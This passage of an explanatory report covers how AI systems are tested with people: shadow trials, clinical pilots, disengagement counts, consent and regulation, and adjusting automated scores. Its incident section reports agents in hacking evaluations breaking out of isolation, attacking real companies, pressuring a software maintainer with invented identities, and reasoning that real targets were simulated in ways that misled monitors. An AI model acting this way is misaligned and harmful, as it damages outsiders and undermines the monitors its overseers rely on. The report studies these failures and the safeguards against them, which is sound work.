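| Difference | 20 | 20 |

Shared errors add equally to both totals, so a team needs to review some of the 920 cases only if it wants to know how often the system is wrong, not just which side is better. The resulting estimate is rough, because 5 errors in a sample of 100 are compatible with anything from about 15 to 104 shared errors. Even if the sample contained no errors, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 28.

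The trial also can't show what would happen if clinicians saw the system's answers. They could correct up to 30 errors and make up to 50 new ones. If they gave up right answers about 35% of the time, as the physicians in the dermatology study did, they would make 17 or 18 new errors. To break even, they would need to accept the system's advice in about 58% of the 30 cases where they were wrong and it was right.

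### Actions that never happened

A silent system doesn't affect what happens, so when its choice differs from the employee's, the trial can't show what that choice would have led to. Suppose the assistant would have put a passenger on a flight through Madrid, but the employee books her through Paris. Nobody finds out whether she would have missed her connection in Madrid, or who would have taken her seat on the flight through Paris.

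In medicine, treatment can make a correct prediction look wrong. If a model predicts that a patient will deteriorate, and a doctor who has noticed the same signs prevents it, the prediction is recorded as a false alarm. *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends silent trials for checking how a model behaves under live conditions, but randomised trials for evidence that patients benefit.

Air traffic control has the same difficulty, since one instruction to a pilot affects the decisions that follow. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's leading air traffic service, addresses it by letting AI controllers act in a digital copy of the airspace. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes how aircraft in this copy follow paths recorded from real flights until they enter a sector that the AI controls.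 A simulator then calculates how each aircraft responds to the AI's instructions, with some random variation, until it leaves the airspace.

People judge the results. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) explains that the project adapted the assessment NATS uses on its basic course for trainee controllers, because good controlling is difficult to express in numbers. For example, a program can easily check that two aircraft stayed the required distance apart, but an instructor might still fail a trainee who gave the instruction to turn so late that a slow reply from the pilot would have caused a conflict.

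The copy can be no more accurate than its model of how aircraft and pilots respond, so it doesn't replace a test on live traffic. According to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), the project also aims to run the world's first live shadow trial of an airspace sector.

### Penda's clinics in Kenya

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinical officers have three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship, and they treat everything from coughs to chronic disease. The pilot tested AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that checks the clinician's notes during the visit but leaves every decision to the clinician. The tool shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for advice the clinician can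 choose to read, and a red pop-up for advice they must acknowledge before continuing.

An earlier version ran only when clinicians asked it to. Penda's staff audited 100 of its answers, rated 85 at 4 or 5 out of 5, and judged none harmful. But clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half it ran in shadow mode, logging alerts that nobody saw. Penda could then compare how often visits in each group ended with an unresolved red alert. The groups differed little in the first month. Reviewers found the alerts generally sound, so the main problem was that clinicians weren't acting on them. Penda responded by coaching clinicians, choosing an enthusiastic colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, and showing clinicians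 how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts then fell substantially.

Penda's staff also found a technical fault by watching clinicians work. With so many people using the tool at once, its answers had become too slow to be useful, which hadn't happened in earlier tests. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. A silent run in all the clinics could probably have revealed the slowdown, because it would have sent the same requests to the model.

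The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had AI Consult rated the notes from 5,666 randomly sampled visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. When GPT-4.1 rated visits instead, the reductions looked larger, at 19% and 22%. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

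The raters saw only the notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so part of the improvement may come from better records of the same care. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### The randomised trial

A second study at Penda began four days after the first ended, with patients' health as the main measure. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts then decided whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. The Gates Foundation paid for the study, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

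Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinician had the tool (2.2%) and for 94 of 4,654 whose clinician didn't (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, perhaps partly because the two groups' patients were spread very unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, for example, had 90 patients in the AI group and 585 in the control group. It would be unwise to read the adjusted figure as a benefit that narrowly missed significance. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

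The notes improved again, with reviewers more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. The two studies agree more than their headline results suggest, since both found better notes and neither found a clear difference in how patients fared. The trial didn't repeat the incentives Penda had used to encourage clinicians to act on alerts, and Penda's regular audits may have left less room for improvement than there would be elsewhere.

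Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts judged 918 to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's choice justified in only 284 cases. A silent trial could have measured the quality of the alerts, but not how clinicians would respond to them.

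Six patients died and 27 went into hospital during the trial. Independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. That doesn't rule out rare harm, and simulations suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such events.

### A chatbot with a physician watching

Unlike the AI at Penda, which advised the clinician, Google's medical chatbot AMIE chatted with patients directly in a pilot at a Boston clinic from April to November 2025. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults typed their symptoms to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked questions, then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician, who received the transcript and a summary.

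A physician watched every chat live over a video call in which the patient shared their screen. The physician had to stop the chat if someone was in immediate danger, if the AI was causing the patient serious distress, if its advice could cause harm, or if the patient asked. Afterwards, the physician corrected any errors with the patient. The researchers began with ten patients, then paused recruitment to check that this supervision worked.

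No physician stopped any of the 100 chats, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Physicians added something three times, once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. The patients were also at relatively low risk, because the clinic had already sent emergencies elsewhere and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints.

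Eight weeks later, three physicians established final diagnoses from the records of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final one in 88 cases (90%), and its first suggestion was right in 55 (56%). Reviewers who didn't know the source rated AMIE's lists and treatment plans about as highly as the clinicians' overall, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective.

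The clinicians in these comparisons were not working independently of AMIE. In 44 of the 60 visits for which clinicians completed a survey, they had read AMIE's output beforehand, so it could have influenced their diagnosis. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in those cases, which could be because some clinicians adopted its suggestion or because the illnesses were easier to diagnose.

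Technical problems with screen-sharing stopped some patients from taking part in the pilot. After 50 chats, AMIE had become so slow that the team switched it from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. The results therefore combine two versions of the system.

A clinic would save no labour if a physician had to watch each patient's conversation with the AI as it happened. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tests an alternative in which AMIE only gathers information, and a physician reviews it later and decides what to tell the patient. AMIE was instructed not to give individual medical advice, and in 60 simulated consultations it complied 90% of the time. In the other 10%, the patient would have read the advice before any physician saw it.

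### Safety drivers and takeovers

Developers of self-driving cars have long used a similar arrangement, in which a trained safety driver sits at the wheel of a prototype on public roads and takes over when something looks wrong. Companies testing in California report these takeovers, called disengagements, and outsiders often use the counts to rank the companies.

The number of takeovers depends on both the car's errors and the driver's caution. As *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* explains, safety drivers learn to take over if they feel at all uncomfortable, so many takeovers are unnecessary. Companies also differ in what they report and how difficult their test roads are. A company that expects outsiders to judge it by this number has a reason to leave out doubtful cases, or even to encourage its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

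Engineers separate the two by asking what would have happened without the takeover. Replaying the recorded sensor data can show why the software missed a cyclist, but not whether the car would have hit her, because after the takeover the recording follows the path the human chose. In a re-simulation, the software keeps control and the simulated car follows its decisions. Applied Intuition, which sells such tools, says in *Using Re-Simulation to Verify an AV Stack Against Disengagements* that engineers can also vary the scene, for example by adding a pedestrian or worse weather.

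Suppose that over the same distance on similar roads, company A's drivers take over 40 times and company B's 10 times. Re-simulation finds that 2 of A's takeovers prevented a collision, compared with 4 of B's. Without these takeovers, B's cars would have crashed twice as often as A's, even though B looks four times as good by the takeover count.

Waymo has used this method to count collisions in its testing. Of 47 collisions and minor contacts in one set of drives, 18 happened on the road and 29 only in simulation, after a driver had taken over. The simulated ones depend on assumptions about what everyone else would have done, such as whether an oncoming driver would have braked or swerved into another lane. Re-simulating takeovers also can't reveal mistakes that the safety driver didn't notice.

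### Does a watching person make a pilot safe?

Supporters of supervised pilots argue that it is acceptable to try an imperfect system on real people if someone can intervene. Penda's managers were willing to extend AI Consult partly because clinicians kept the final decision. Brodeur and colleagues call their supervision rigorous and conservative. The physician who explained when to seek emergency care gave the patient information that could have mattered.

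Critics have two different objections. One is that the person may not catch the errors, because of automation bias or because they can't react in time. The other applies even to an excellent supervisor, whose corrections make the system look safer than it is. If the system makes a harmful error in a share *f* of cases and the supervisor catches a share *d* of those errors, the rate of harm in the pilot is

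*f* × (1 − *d*)

With *f* at 2% and *d* at 90%, harm occurs in 0.2% of cases. If the company then removes the supervisor, the rate rises tenfold to 2%. An improved system can do more harm if it makes the supervisor less attentive. If *f* falls to 1% but *d* falls to 75%, harm occurs in 0.25% of cases.

The second objection is easier to answer, because a team can record every correction and work out what would have happened without it. The published results include AMIE's three corrections, but someone who read only that there were no safety stops would miss them. The first objection is harder to answer, because an error the supervisor overlooks leaves no correction to record. The airline could have a second employee check a random sample of the bookings the first one approved. If the second employee finds many errors, the airline shouldn't count on the first to protect passengers, even if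 it has received few complaints.

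## Keeping tests from harming real people and systems

Each real element in a test makes the result more informative and a failure more harmful. Suppose the airline tests its assistant on a copy of the booking system but connects it to the real email service to see whether its messages reach people. If the assistant emails a real passenger about a cancellation it invented, the passenger may miss a flight. In 2026, several organisations testing AI agents' hacking skills found that the agents had attacked people and companies outside the test.

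Most of these tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent tries to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The testers switched off the filters that normally block hacking to find out the most a model could do. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, argues that controlled internet access is also sometimes critical, because real attackers can use the internet. An agent that can't look anything up or download a tool may seem less dangerous than it is.

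Testers also repeat these exercises many times, which makes even a rare accident more likely to happen at least once. Irregular runs thousands of simulations before a typical release, and says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. If one run in 20,000 harms an outsider, 10,000 runs have about a 39% chance of harming at least one outsider.

### The 2026 incidents

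According to Lawfare, during an internal test of hacking skills in July, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets.

Anthropic then searched its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations in 6 of 141,006 test runs. Irregular had built the test environments. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

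In four of the six runs, an AI model attacked a company that happened to share the fictional target's name, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. In the last, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

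In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

Other Irregular customers were affected. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a real website during an Irregular test. Meta confirmed a similar case the next day, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Meta's model Muse Spark entered another company's systems and changed part of their internal environment, according to The National CIO Review's *Meta AI Model Hacks External System During Security Test*. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* names Google among the companies that have disclosed undesired behaviour by agents.

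Irregular says the incidents its customers disclosed came from a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. In either case, mistakes at one supplier led to incidents at three AI companies.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models in simulated networks. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

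Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went out of bounds, as did one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These aren't reliable failure rates, because the runs affected each other. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts, which later agents found and used. Testers can reset a simulated network between runs, but they can't reset the internet.

METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, but an initial scan can miss cases, as Anthropic's did.

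### When part of the exercise is real

An agent that has been told everything around it is an exercise can dismiss anything real it meets as part of the exercise. Test environments often contain realistic details, so a realistic target is poor evidence that the exercise has ended. Mythos 5 reasoned early in its run that publishing the harmful code would be wrong on the real internet. It then took a calendar date in 2026 and genuine security certificates it didn't recognise as signs that the setting was staged. The research model checked whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica.

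Unlike models that recognise a test, these two mistook real systems for one, and outsiders bore the consequences.

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values. By September, it had concluded that the models were also reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. Its researchers replayed parts of Mythos 5's run with clearer signs that the setting was real. The model admitted possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

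The Indian Express reports that in AISI's follow-up study, Mythos 5 attacked just as often when researchers repeatedly told it that its target was a real person unconnected with the test. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, adds that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the AISI run, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

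An accurate description of the setting would therefore not have been enough to make the test safe with Mythos 5. It might have helped with Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked the company with the matching name. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

### Isolation and stand-ins

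Since the incidents, the organisations have isolated tests by default and begun checking that the isolation works. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company should train its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI has put several barriers around these models, and its strongest models continually try to get through the barriers. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access. Irregular says testers should recheck fictional names before every run, because people keep registering new web addresses.

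Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to verify the isolation before each evaluation and to have the model look for weaknesses in it under close human supervision. Testers should also confirm that the task can be solved. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

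Anthropic also wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a configuration error gives the agent access, the second sentence becomes false, but the first still applies. The instructions need to cover every connection the agent has. AISI's prompt named the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't explain how they were allowed to use the internet. Such rules make tests somewhat less realistic, since a criminal wouldn't give them to an agent and they may reveal what the test measures.

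Full simulation takes more resources. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later AISI test in which two OpenAI models took control of a fictional company's research network in every completed run. The network had no real users or human defenders, and it lacked the cloud services most organisations rely on. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. A configuration error had also given the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so testers need to check simulated networks just as carefully.

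Testers can let an agent reach only approved addresses, a middle option between full simulation and the open internet. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* describes a proposal to start with simulated networks and copied services, then add authorised targets with decoy data. Testers would use outside systems only in exceptional cases.

Stand-ins protect real people and systems, but a model may recognize them as stand-ins. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models took the harmful action only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so the result can't show whether they would hold back with real people.

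### Monitoring, stopping and notice

Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and only after the runs had ended. A random 1% sample of its 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six harmful runs. The office of US Rep. Casar objected in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

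People can't watch thousands of runs that each last many hours, so in the new systems software monitors the runs first and alerts a person when needed. Anthropic now uses a model that blocks attempts to leave the test environment before they take effect, ends the task and alerts someone. AISI has also introduced live monitoring of its tests. Its general security monitoring had noticed the July activity three days after it began. At OpenAI, a model reached the internet during training in September. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

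A persuasive agent can mislead a monitor. Anthropic tried a set of monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, but they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the setting as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Irregular adds that monitoring is also difficult because an agent doing exactly what a hacking test asks looks suspicious too.

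Stopping a run early protects outsiders but leaves the result incomplete. Testers may underestimate what the agent can do if they count stopped runs as failures, but leaving these runs out discards the ones in which it was most persistent. The agent also needs a way to stop. In Anthropic's fourth incident, the model broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task.

Whole testing programmes also need rules for when to stop. Anthropic and AISI both paused their riskiest tests. Anthropic had resumed by the end of August, and AISI resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Voluntary guidance from three US agencies, described in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, recommends shutdown policies that also cover monitor failures. Before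 restarting, operators should check that the monitors, logs and barriers work.

Anthropic contacted the three organisations three days after it found the first incidents. The two it reached hadn't noticed anything. AISI informed GitHub, which hosted the software project, and worked with it to notify the users involved. The Record criticised Irregular for not saying whether it had notified those affected, although Irregular says in its post that it made sure they were notified. Testers can identify victims only if they know which runs used a faulty setup, so SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* calls for a record of every evaluation.

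Independent reviewers can check such accounts. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. The METR employees can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

Telling people about a test beforehand can make it less realistic, while telling them afterward does not. If AISI had warned the maintainer to expect fake contributors, the refusal would have been weak evidence of how people respond to an unexpected approach.

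### Consent, withdrawal and reversal

The maintainer became part of a test without agreeing to it. Recruited participants can agree, but only if they know what the test involves. Telling them is difficult when the test depends on hiding something, such as the human operator in a Wizard of Oz test or the fact that the shopping assistant in Google's clothing study was deliberately bad. In a low-risk test, the team can tell participants at the start that it will explain some details later, then do so and offer to delete their data.

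Letting people refuse or leave a test affects who takes part, as METR found when developers refused to work without AI. The airline shouldn't make either harder, but it can report how many people refused or left, and at what stage.

Someone also has to be able to undo what the system does. In a supervised trial, the airline could keep a passenger's old booking until an employee has approved the new one. This would hold two seats for one passenger, so flights would look fuller during the trial than in normal use.

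### Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act

In the European Union, Article 60 of the AI Act sets conditions for testing certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions before release, outside the supervised schemes that regulators run. It covers uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants. The rebooking assistant probably isn't one of them, but the airline could still use the conditions as a checklist:

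- The developer submits a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which must approve the plan and the test. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, this counts as approval unless national law rules that out.
- The developer registers the test and is based in the EU or has a legal representative there.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary, and at most six months. The developer can extend it by up to six months after notifying the authority and explaining why.
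- People who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability have appropriate protection, and so do any data that leave the EU.
- Any organisation that will use the system in the test receives the relevant information and instructions, and signs an agreement on who is responsible for what.
- Qualified people oversee the test, and someone can effectively reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.
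- Participants give informed consent. The exception is law enforcement, if asking for consent would prevent the test. The test must then have no negative effect on the people involved, and the developer must delete their personal data afterwards.

Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering a disadvantage, and can ask for the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data. If a serious incident occurs, the developer must report it and either reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test until it has done so. If the developer can't reduce the danger, it must end the test. The developer is also liable under EU and national law for damage the test causes.

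Article 61 requires the developer to explain the test's purpose, conditions, expected length and possible inconvenience before people consent. The developer must also explain their right to refuse or withdraw and how to ask for a decision to be reversed, and give them contact details and the test's identification number. It must record the consent with a date and give the participant a copy.

Officials' silence can count as approval, so a test may begin without any of them having examined the plan. Meeting the requirement that decisions be reversible also depends on timing. An employer can reconsider a wrongly rejected applicant only while the job is still open, so it would have to delay filling the job or have a person check each rejection first.

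The Digital Omnibus amended the Act in 2026. The European Commission's proposal for it included extending Article 60 to AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, so makers of such products should consult the amended text.

### Testers who see disturbing material

Red teamers and the people who label a model's answers may have to read about abuse or suicide for hours, and some have to provoke such answers themselves. Organizers can list the subjects in advance, because a general warning that "some content may be upsetting" is too vague for people to decide whether to take part. They can also let people decline any subject without losing pay, limit the time spent on the worst material, and offer confidential counselling during and after the project.

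If most testers decline a subject, the results will provide little evidence about it, and the team may need specialists who have chosen that work. Software can remove duplicates and blur images before people review the material, but it may hide details that a judge needs. A bonus for each error found is a poor choice here because it rewards people for continuing when they want to stop.

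## Combining human tests with automated evaluation

A program can send an assistant thousands of abusive messages without anyone writing or reading them. To find out whether the results hold for real users, a developer needs people to try some of the same tasks. The developer can then use the difference between the two sets of results to correct the automated score. This helps more when the automated results are better at predicting what happens with people on each task.

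### What each kind of test does better

| | Fully automated evaluation | Human-in-the-loop test |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $0.61 for a retail conversation in τ-bench in 2024 | About £1.20 per response in the Oxford medical trial, $11 per conversation about maths or writing, $300 per task for METR's software developers |
| Speed | Hundreds of conversations overnight | Weeks or months, including recruitment |
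| Repeatability | Identical tasks and starting conditions, although the system's answers still vary | People remember earlier attempts, and no two people behave alike |
| Rare inputs | As many as the tester can think of or generate | Some that nobody thought of, but few of any one kind |
| Closeness to use | Depends on how well the simulated users, surroundings and scorer match the real ones | Real reactions, though often to invented problems |

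Automation is most useful when a developer needs to run the same test twice. If the airline adds a sentence about refunds to its assistant's instructions, it can run the same 500 tasks on the old and new versions overnight and read the conversations that used to succeed and now fail. Software developers call this a regression check. Volunteers can't repeat a test as exactly, and tests with people may also need approval. NIST's *ARIA Design Document*, for example, requires the agency's Research Protections Office to approve a test before anyone enrols.

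The number of conversations matters most for rare errors. To have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs in one conversation in 10,000, the airline needs about 30,000 conversations. At the prices in the table, these would cost about $18,000 with simulated customers and $330,000 with people at $11 each. But the simulated conversations must include whatever triggers the error. If half-finished sentences confuse the assistant and the simulated customer always writes full ones, 30,000 conversations will not reveal the error. NIST's Mark Przybocki argues in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that human testers can reveal effects "that are not known ahead of time".

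Some tests are too dangerous to run with people. Nobody should step in front of a prototype car to see whether it brakes, and an airline shouldn't strand a passenger in a medical emergency to see what its assistant advises.

However, repeating the same tasks many times can give false precision. If the airline runs ten tasks 100 times each, it will know very accurately how the assistant does on those ten tasks, but not how it does on the thousands of problems passengers bring. Executive Gov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* describes February 2026 guidance that separates these two quantities because their uncertainty must be calculated differently. Running 1,000 different tasks once each is usually a better use of the money.

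*NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance* (Smith, 2026) reports that another NIST document makes a similar distinction. The draft recommends automated benchmarks for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and describes them as less effective for subjective or changing tasks and for evaluations that involve people.

### When the scorer is wrong

Programming looks ideal for automatic scoring because a program can check another program. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a fix, and tests check whether it works. Professional developers screened the problems before OpenAI released this version in 2024.

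In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. OpenAI had picked the problems most likely to be faulty, so the rate among the other 362 is probably lower, but the audit didn't measure it.

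The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which makes the faulty tests more misleading. If a test rejects every correct solution except the published fix, a model can pass by reproducing that fix from its training data, but fails if it works out a different solution. The score then reflects memorization more than programming skill. A new benchmark's scorer also needs checking, so OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection of the same kind, in 2026 as well.

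Tests can also accept fixes that maintainers would reject. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers of some of the projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed the tests. They would have rejected about half, even after METR adjusted for the fact that maintainers also reject some human-written fixes. A fix can pass every test and still be hard to read or break another part of the program, so the pass rate overstates how much of the agents' code is ready to use. However, the agents had only one attempt, while human contributors can revise their work after comments, so the result doesn't show that agents can't write acceptable code.

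An automatic score can thus be too low because some successes are marked as failures, and too high because some failures are marked as passes. These errors may partly cancel out in the average. Teams tend to check only the failures when a score disappoints them, which would correct the first error but miss the second. The airline should have its staff review a random sample of both passes and failures.

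### The same applications with scripts, attackers and ordinary users

In NIST's ARIA pilot, annotators judged how the same applications handled fixed prompts, red teamers and ordinary field testers. The pilot shows how much a result can depend on who writes the prompts. Every application had to return to the same starting state before each session.

The three scenarios stand in for risks that NIST couldn't test directly. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, explain that television spoilers represent dangerous information, such as details about biological materials. The application has to know the plot without revealing later episodes to the viewer, and a failure harms nobody. Meal planning stands in for worse service to some groups of people, and travel planning for false statements made with confidence. One weakness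 of these substitutes is that developers may have trained a model extensively to withhold weapons information but very little to withhold television spoilers.

The fixed prompts can't adapt to the application's answers. In the meal-planning script, the tester asks for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, then for versions that are vegetarian, under $50, free of nuts and suitable for someone with coeliac disease. In one message, the tester asks for the food "the more raw, the better". In the last, the tester complains that the ingredients include no cheese, which makes no sense if the application has just included some.

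*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes how NIST turned annotations and questionnaire answers into scores. NIST converted each one to a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk. For each kind of test, it averaged the annotators' labels, took the median of the field testers' answers, and then averaged those two results. The fixed prompts have only annotators' labels, because no user was there to give an opinion. The overall score is the highest of the three test scores.

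Some of the annotators' questions applied to only one or two of the three kinds of test, which could explain part of any difference between them. The table therefore also gives averages for the five questions that annotators answered in all three, on matters such as response quality and out-of-date information. These averages are calculated from the scores NIST (2025) published.

| | Fixed prompts | Attackers | Ordinary users |
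|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner, published score | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Travel planner, five shared questions | 0.72 | 3.04 | 2.13 |
| TV guide, published score | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| TV guide, five shared questions | 2.29 | 3.74 | 2.88 |
| Meal planner, published score | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |
| Meal planner, five shared questions | 6.30 | 3.41 | 2.84 |

NIST warns that comparisons between the applications are not meaningful, because each one did a different task. Within a row, the different kinds of test gave clearly different results. A developer who had used only fixed prompts would have thought the travel planner almost free of risk and the meal planner seriously risky. Ordinary users had worse results with the travel planner than the fixed prompts suggested, and better results with the meal planner, so no standard adjustment to the fixed-prompt scores would have corrected both.

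For the travel and meal planners, results on the shared questions nearly match the published scores, so the disagreement between the tests comes mainly from the conversations, not the choice of questions. The TV guide's published score, however, was highest with ordinary users, while on the shared questions it did worst with attackers. The field testers' own opinions, which scored 5.00, had raised the published figure. The published values fit a seven-point scale spread evenly from 0 to 10, on which 5.00 is the middle answer, so these users were probably lukewarm about the TV guide rather than unhappy with it.

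Greenberg and colleagues offer three explanations for the meal planner's results. Users may have missed problems that the annotators saw, the application may handle single scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble real meal planning. The first seems less likely because the annotators also read the field testers' conversations and scored them at 3.56 overall, far below the 6.30 they gave the scripted ones. Unrealistic prompts are a more likely cause, though the evidence isn't enough to distinguish this from a real weakness with isolated prompts.

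All of these figures are rough because they draw on 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions. Greenberg and colleagues caution that the meal planner's highest scores come from small samples. Using the highest of the three scores as the overall result is cautious, since a good result in one test can't hide a bad one in another. But it also makes the result less reliable, because when every score contains random error, the highest is the most likely to have been pushed up by chance.

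The annotators also needed checking. Before calibration, they judged in 185 of 630 definite verdicts (29%) that an application had broken its rules on what to share or withhold. In the calibrated set, they did so in 49 of 267 (18%). The two sets may cover different dialogues, so calibration may not explain the whole change.

In September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which describes the components of this kind of evaluation. A developer can't work out from the pilot's scores how to combine the three results into an estimate of how often the system will fail. Making that estimate requires using the same tasks in the human and automated tests.

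### Correcting a simulated score

Suppose the airline has a large collection of realistic rebooking tasks and wants to know how often its assistant would succeed with people. For each task, let *h* be 1 if the assistant succeeds with a person and 0 if it fails, and let *s* be the same for a simulated customer. On any task,

*h* = *s* + (*h* − *s*)

The same is true of the averages. The success rate with people equals the success rate with simulated customers plus the average difference between the two. The airline can measure the simulated rate cheaply on many tasks. It needs people only to measure the difference, which it can do by running a smaller set of tasks with both people and simulated customers.

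estimate = average of *s* on the large set + average of (*h* − *s*) on the paired set

The assistant succeeds in 78% of 1,000 simulated runs, each on a different task. The airline then runs each of 100 other tasks with both a simulated customer and a volunteer. The assistant succeeds on 77% of these tasks with simulated customers and 64% with volunteers, which is 13 points lower. Subtracting 13 points from 78% gives an estimated success rate of 65% with people.

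Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, because the simulated results act as predictions of the human ones. The method doesn't need an accurate simulator. If the simulated customers were so easy to serve that the assistant succeeded 95% of the time, the paired tasks would show a larger difference and the correction would grow to match. But both sets have to be random samples of the same kind of task. If the airline gave volunteers only short tasks, it would measure the difference for short tasks and wrongly apply it to tasks of every length.

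Random error enters at both steps. If the large set has *N* tasks and the paired set has *n*, the variance of the estimate is

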